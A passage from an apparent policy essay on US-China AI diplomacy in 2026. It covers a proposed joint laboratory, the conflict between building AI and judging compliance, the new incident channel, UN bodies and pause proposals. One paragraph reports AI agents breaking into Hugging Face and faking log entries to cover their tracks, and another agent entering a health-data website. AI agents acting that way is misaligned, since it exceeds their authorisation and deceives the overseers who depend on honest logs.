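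Specialising in safety research would make the laboratory less threatening. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of its resources for foundational work, such as tools for understanding what happens inside a model and systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour. Both powers could use the results. But Juijn and colleagues also hope to "topple the game board" with a new approach to AI. If that approach worked, the laboratory would suddenly be at the frontier. Verification tools would be a safer speciality, because a device that checks another developer's training run is of little use for training a model.

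Threatening to start the project might also be more useful than running it. Forethought's note mentions an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. Democracies outside the United States could threaten to build one, to cut corners on safety, or to sell its models to China unless Washington agreed to an international project. MacAskill concedes that many such threats look far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He also thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little from Washington.

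This is a dangerous way to bargain. The threat puts pressure on Washington only because carrying it out would make the race worse, and if Washington refused, the Europeans would have to back down or become the third competitor. In MacAskill's milder version, the other democracies buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in an international project.

Brundage's method could bring rivals into the joint project gradually, without threats. One company commits 1 per cent of its computing power, a second does the same, the first raises its share to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed. This resembles Osgood's small reciprocal steps, except that the participants merge their work instead of slowing it down. However, a company that had committed 3 per cent of its computing power could still use the other 97 per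 cent to race.

### Building and judging

An international institution that builds AI and also decides whether the United States and China have kept to their limits would gain whenever either competitor had to stop. Both governments would therefore discount its accusations.

An accusation of cheating can be much less convincing when it comes from a body that is also competing. Suppose other governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is cheating, and that the body would accuse it 60 per cent of the time if it were. If they think a neutral body would accuse an innocent China 5 per cent of the time, its accusation raises their estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 per cent. If they think a competing body would do so 30 per cent of the time, its accusation raises their estimate to only 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33 per cent. On Ginsburg and McAdams's theory, a competing body could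 still help to settle what an unclear rule means.

Inspections would be even harder, because the inspectors would visit competitors' data centres and then return to colleagues who train models. Brundage expects his project to be a "sponge" for algorithmic ideas from around the world, which would help its research but alarm the competitors it inspects.

Europe already has a mild form of this conflict. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier AI (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Three months earlier, her Commission had picked the consortium meant to match the best models. She can sincerely want both, but limiting the leaders also gives a laggard time to catch up, so Washington and Beijing would have reason to question the motive behind any limit Brussels proposed.

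A judge does need people who understand how to build frontier AI, and a laboratory is a good place to train them. Petropoulos and colleagues give their proposed laboratory two boards of outside experts to audit its work and advise on releasing models. These boards could hold the laboratory accountable, but its member governments would appoint or approve the experts, so a competitor would be unlikely to accept them as neutral.

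The inspectorate and the laboratory would be better kept apart, with separate staff and budgets and a ban on passing inspection data to the laboratory. The laboratory could still develop verification tools and be the first developer to undergo inspection. American and Chinese officials could then see how much the inspectors learned there before letting them into data centres at home.

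## The bodies and channels available in 2026

No inspectorate of that kind exists for AI. By late November 2026, the United States and China had a bilateral dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they took part in some wider bodies. How useful each of these could be as a focal point depends on whether it includes both states, whether it defines what counts as restraint and can issue a finding, how fast it can act, and whether a rival body claims the same role.

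### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. But when Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

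Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, 李 (2026) reported in *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* that China's foreign ministry wanted to work with Washington to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

Economic officials then took charge. On 19–20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent focused on getting a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

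Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and late on 25 September the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI, which establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments were to hold the next exchange by November and open a bilateral channel for incidents.

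The United States and China disagreed from the start about where the dialogue might lead. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing was ready to continue the exchanges and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A bilateral arrangement suits both positions for now, but it would be hard to turn into a body that includes other countries.

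### What happened in November

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

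It is hard to establish what they agreed on AI, because the participants described it differently:

- **Trump, 19 November.** He told NBC that both leaders thought some limits would be good, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.
- **Trump, 20 November.** He told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.
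- **Bessent, 20 November.** He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.
- **China's account.** Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

Even Bessent's account has two versions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second might require only that a general approve the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account includes no specific limits on military systems.

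VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. It is therefore weaker in one respect than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but gave both governments the same wording. Without shared wording, each government could honestly describe a different promise if an AI system selected targets in a future conflict. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

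The leaders' conversation does not seem to have counted as the exchange promised for November. Five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the date as the 27th and describes online and in-person preparations. No other report confirms the date, and nothing public confirms that the session took place.

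Both presidents' delegations in Shenzhen included the officials in charge of the trade talks, but neither list of participants contains a science minister or the head of an AI safety institute. Bessent and He have the advantage of meeting often and having direct access to their leaders. But putting them in charge also exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions two deadlines that could cause a dispute. China's suspension of its ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States was to expire in late November, and the trade truce faces a deadline in January. Beijing has already broken off nuclear talks because of Taiwan, so it might also break off AI talks because of a dispute about chips.

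### An alarm without a trigger

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the year's diplomacy, and it could help each government distinguish an accident from a violation before retaliating. But the governments have not published its terms, and the fact sheet does not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The contents of an alert are also unclear.

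Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested several possible triggers. Paul Triolo, who has called the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy, thinks one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and faked log entries to cover their tracks. Australia has since reported that one of OpenAI's agents got into an official website for health data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it would take serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

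Triolo's threshold could generate frequent alerts, most of them about harmless intrusions. Chan's would generate few, but under it a government might stay silent about an intrusion that its rival had noticed and misread.

An alert is useful only if it changes what the other side believes. Suppose Beijing finds an American company's agent inside a Chinese hospital's network and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. It expects Washington to report 80 per cent of accidents and to pass off 20 per cent of attacks as accidents. A prompt warning from Washington that the incident was an accident lowers Beijing's estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 per cent. If no warning comes, the estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent.

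Now suppose that the two sides have never agreed on which accidents trigger a warning, and Beijing thinks Washington would report only 30 per cent of them. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate only to 22 per cent, and silence raises it only to 33 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the missing definition matters, because a vague channel hardly changes what either side believes. If the trigger were well defined, silence would be grounds for suspicion.

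This supports Triolo's view that both governments need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without such rules, a company that hid an accident from the US government would make that government look guilty to the Chinese government. Triolo also thinks the channel would need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

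The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents may be a better precedent for the channel than the Cold War hotline that people have compared it to. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. Both governments therefore knew which events required a message. A similar agreement on AI might cover any agent that enters a foreign network without authorisation and keeps operating after its developer has tried to stop it.

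A channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Triolo thinks the AI channel could still be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Explaining what an AI agent did may mean revealing how the company built it, or which weakness in the victim's software let it in.

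### The bodies of the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two institutions for AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can be nationals of the same country. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, but does not recommend policies.

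The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deal only with non-military AI, so neither could clarify the Shenzhen understanding about human control of military decisions.

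When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American and Chinese scientists both sit on the panel, but the US government does not support it. That opposition matters because a scientific assessment helps restraint only if it persuades the less worried government, which is unlikely if that government has already rejected the panel.

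The panel also has a competitor in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out of the summit series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Two reports that agree could be more persuasive than one, but if they disagreed about a risk, each government could cite the one that suited it.

### Institutes and summits

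Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members compare methods and jointly test AI systems. They have no authority over each other's developers, and China is not a member.

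Of these bodies, the network has the most relevant skills. Its members can already examine openly released Chinese models, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 showed. They cannot examine models that Chinese companies keep private, and China has no equivalent access to unreleased American models. In 2025 China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several existing research institutions. Joint tests would be a modest first step, since both sides could test an open model with agreed methods and compare results without revealing secrets.

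The summits have included both leading states more often, although their commitment has varied. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States did not. Both endorsed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

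The Seoul commitments come closer to defining restraint than anything else from these bodies. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise its policy, so a rival government would learn little from an announcement that a company had stayed below its thresholds.

### China's proposed organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as its provisional headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. China says the organisation would encourage cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI and coordinate rules and standards.

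The organisation could attract countries that want computing power, training and models more than they want limits. But it would be poorly placed to judge a dispute between the United States and China, because China proposed it and would host it. The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI in general, so it is unlikely to accept a version based in Shanghai. China presents the organisation as compatible with its support for the UN, but the organisation and the UN could both set standards for the same systems.

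### How the candidates compare

| Body or channel | Are both leading states inside? | Does it define restraint? | Can it issue a finding? | How fast can it act? | Does a rival claim its role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | No | No, but each side could warn the other | Alerts perhaps within hours; dialogue every few months | Not for two-way alerts |
| UN scientific panel | Scientists from both, but Washington opposed it | No | On the science, not on a state's conduct | Once a year | Yes, the *International AI Safety Report* |
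| UN Global Dialogue | Open to both, but Washington opposes global governance | No | No | Once a year | Yes, the summits |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Only the United States | No | Test results for particular models | Probably weeks or months | In part, China's own association |
| Summit series | Usually both | Only through companies' own thresholds | No | About once a year | Yes, the UN Global Dialogue |
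| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Only China | No | Not on a state's compliance | Unclear | Yes, the UN |

The bilateral channel is the best focal point of the group, because both leading states take part and it could act within hours. Its main weakness is the lack of a definition, which could be easier to fix than the other bodies' weaknesses because two governments can write one faster than a hundred or more can. Competition is strongest among the general forums, where three overlapping venues for discussing AI rules could split states' expectations about which one to use.

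None of the candidates could publish a finding on whether a state had broken a commitment and what should happen next, as the joint office did in the 90-day example. Neither government has promised the other that it will limit AI development, so a body would have no commitment to judge. A stronger panel or a better-staffed channel would not change this on its own.

The most likely first term concerns testing before release. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and Bessent suggested a similar direction in his speech of 10 November. Such a rule would suit the present dialogue because each government could apply it to its own companies and check the other country's released models for signs of testing.

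Requiring tests before release would not slow training, though, and it would miss models that companies use only internally. It could even make secret acceleration easier by giving developers another reason to keep their best models internal. The two governments could avoid this by requiring tests once a model reached a certain capability, whether or not the company planned to release it.

### Plan A

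The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes a much more ambitious plan, Plan A, in which the competing states pause AI development and check that the others have too. In Gan's main example, which uses some of the group's numbers, monitoring could sustain such a pause for about 19 months.

The arrangements of November 2026 fall far short of a pause of this kind. A verified pause needs inspectors in data centres, while the governments have not yet published who would answer an alert. It also needs agreed limits, and the two presidents have not discussed what even minimal limits would be.

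But the steps in between could be small. Drawing up a list of incidents that both sides must report would give them practice at agreeing on definitions. They could then use the same channel and staff to give advance notice of large training runs, and only later consider pausing one kind of training. Each step would be useful even if the next never came, which matters when neither government has accepted the final goal.

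A pause has some support in Washington. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned on 22 November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence. Trump has moved slightly, from reluctance about new guardrails in September to joint guardrails with China in November. He still opposes what he calls globalist regulation, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent's argument favours racing, though it leaves room for rules about accidents and weapons.

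### Whether a crisis would help

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argued in March 2026 that a crisis could open the way to coordination on AI. One plausible mechanism is that a serious accident could suddenly raise a government's estimate of the danger, perhaps far enough to make mutual pacing worthwhile. If everyone saw the accident, each government would also know that the other had seen it.

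The events of 2026 offer limited support. The two governments agreed on an incident channel about two months after the July attack on Hugging Face, and Trump announced joint guardrails while under pressure over a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But Trump and Xi had already revived the subject in May, so the attack cannot explain why the talks resumed. It may help explain why the talks produced an incident channel rather than a limit on training.

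A crisis could also intensify the race. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so no government had to decide whether a rival had attacked it. If a Chinese AI agent had shut down American hospitals, the US government might have concluded that it needed stronger AI of its own. An accident can make both sides more worried about the technology, about each other, or both, and only the first clearly favours restraint.

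Timing is also a problem, because a crisis is more likely to produce an agreement if negotiators have already drafted one. The nuclear test ban followed soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but American and Soviet negotiators had spent years on its terms beforehand. AI negotiators would have no such draft. In *Intelligence Rising*, the players who waited until advanced AI was close usually failed to agree on terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider. His advice, which fits the Cuban case, is that governments prepare before then by working out concrete scenarios for how such errors could start or escalate a war.

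### Whether relations allow more

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September result may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks about cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

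The models in earlier sections support only part of his argument. A laggard close behind has little reason to accept a permanent second place, which is why Stafford and Trager's exchange fails when the gap is small. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a small gap makes a mutual pause easier to reach. A close race may therefore rule out a bargain that preserves the American lead but still allow one that treats both sides equally.

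The politics of 2026 support McGuire's view more strongly than the structure of the game does. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before its president went to discuss joint safeguards. Sisson and Georgetown University's Sam Bresnick had also expected little from November. Bresnick thought the realistic goal was for each government to explain how it saw the risks of advanced AI and what it could do at home to reduce them. By that standard the year was a modest success, because the United States and China were discussing the subject again after a long gap.

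Trump's announcement of joint guardrails is the best evidence so far that McGuire's limit could change, but he released no text, set no date and named no negotiator. He and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An agreement there on which incidents each side must report, or which tests developers must pass, would go beyond what they agreed in September.
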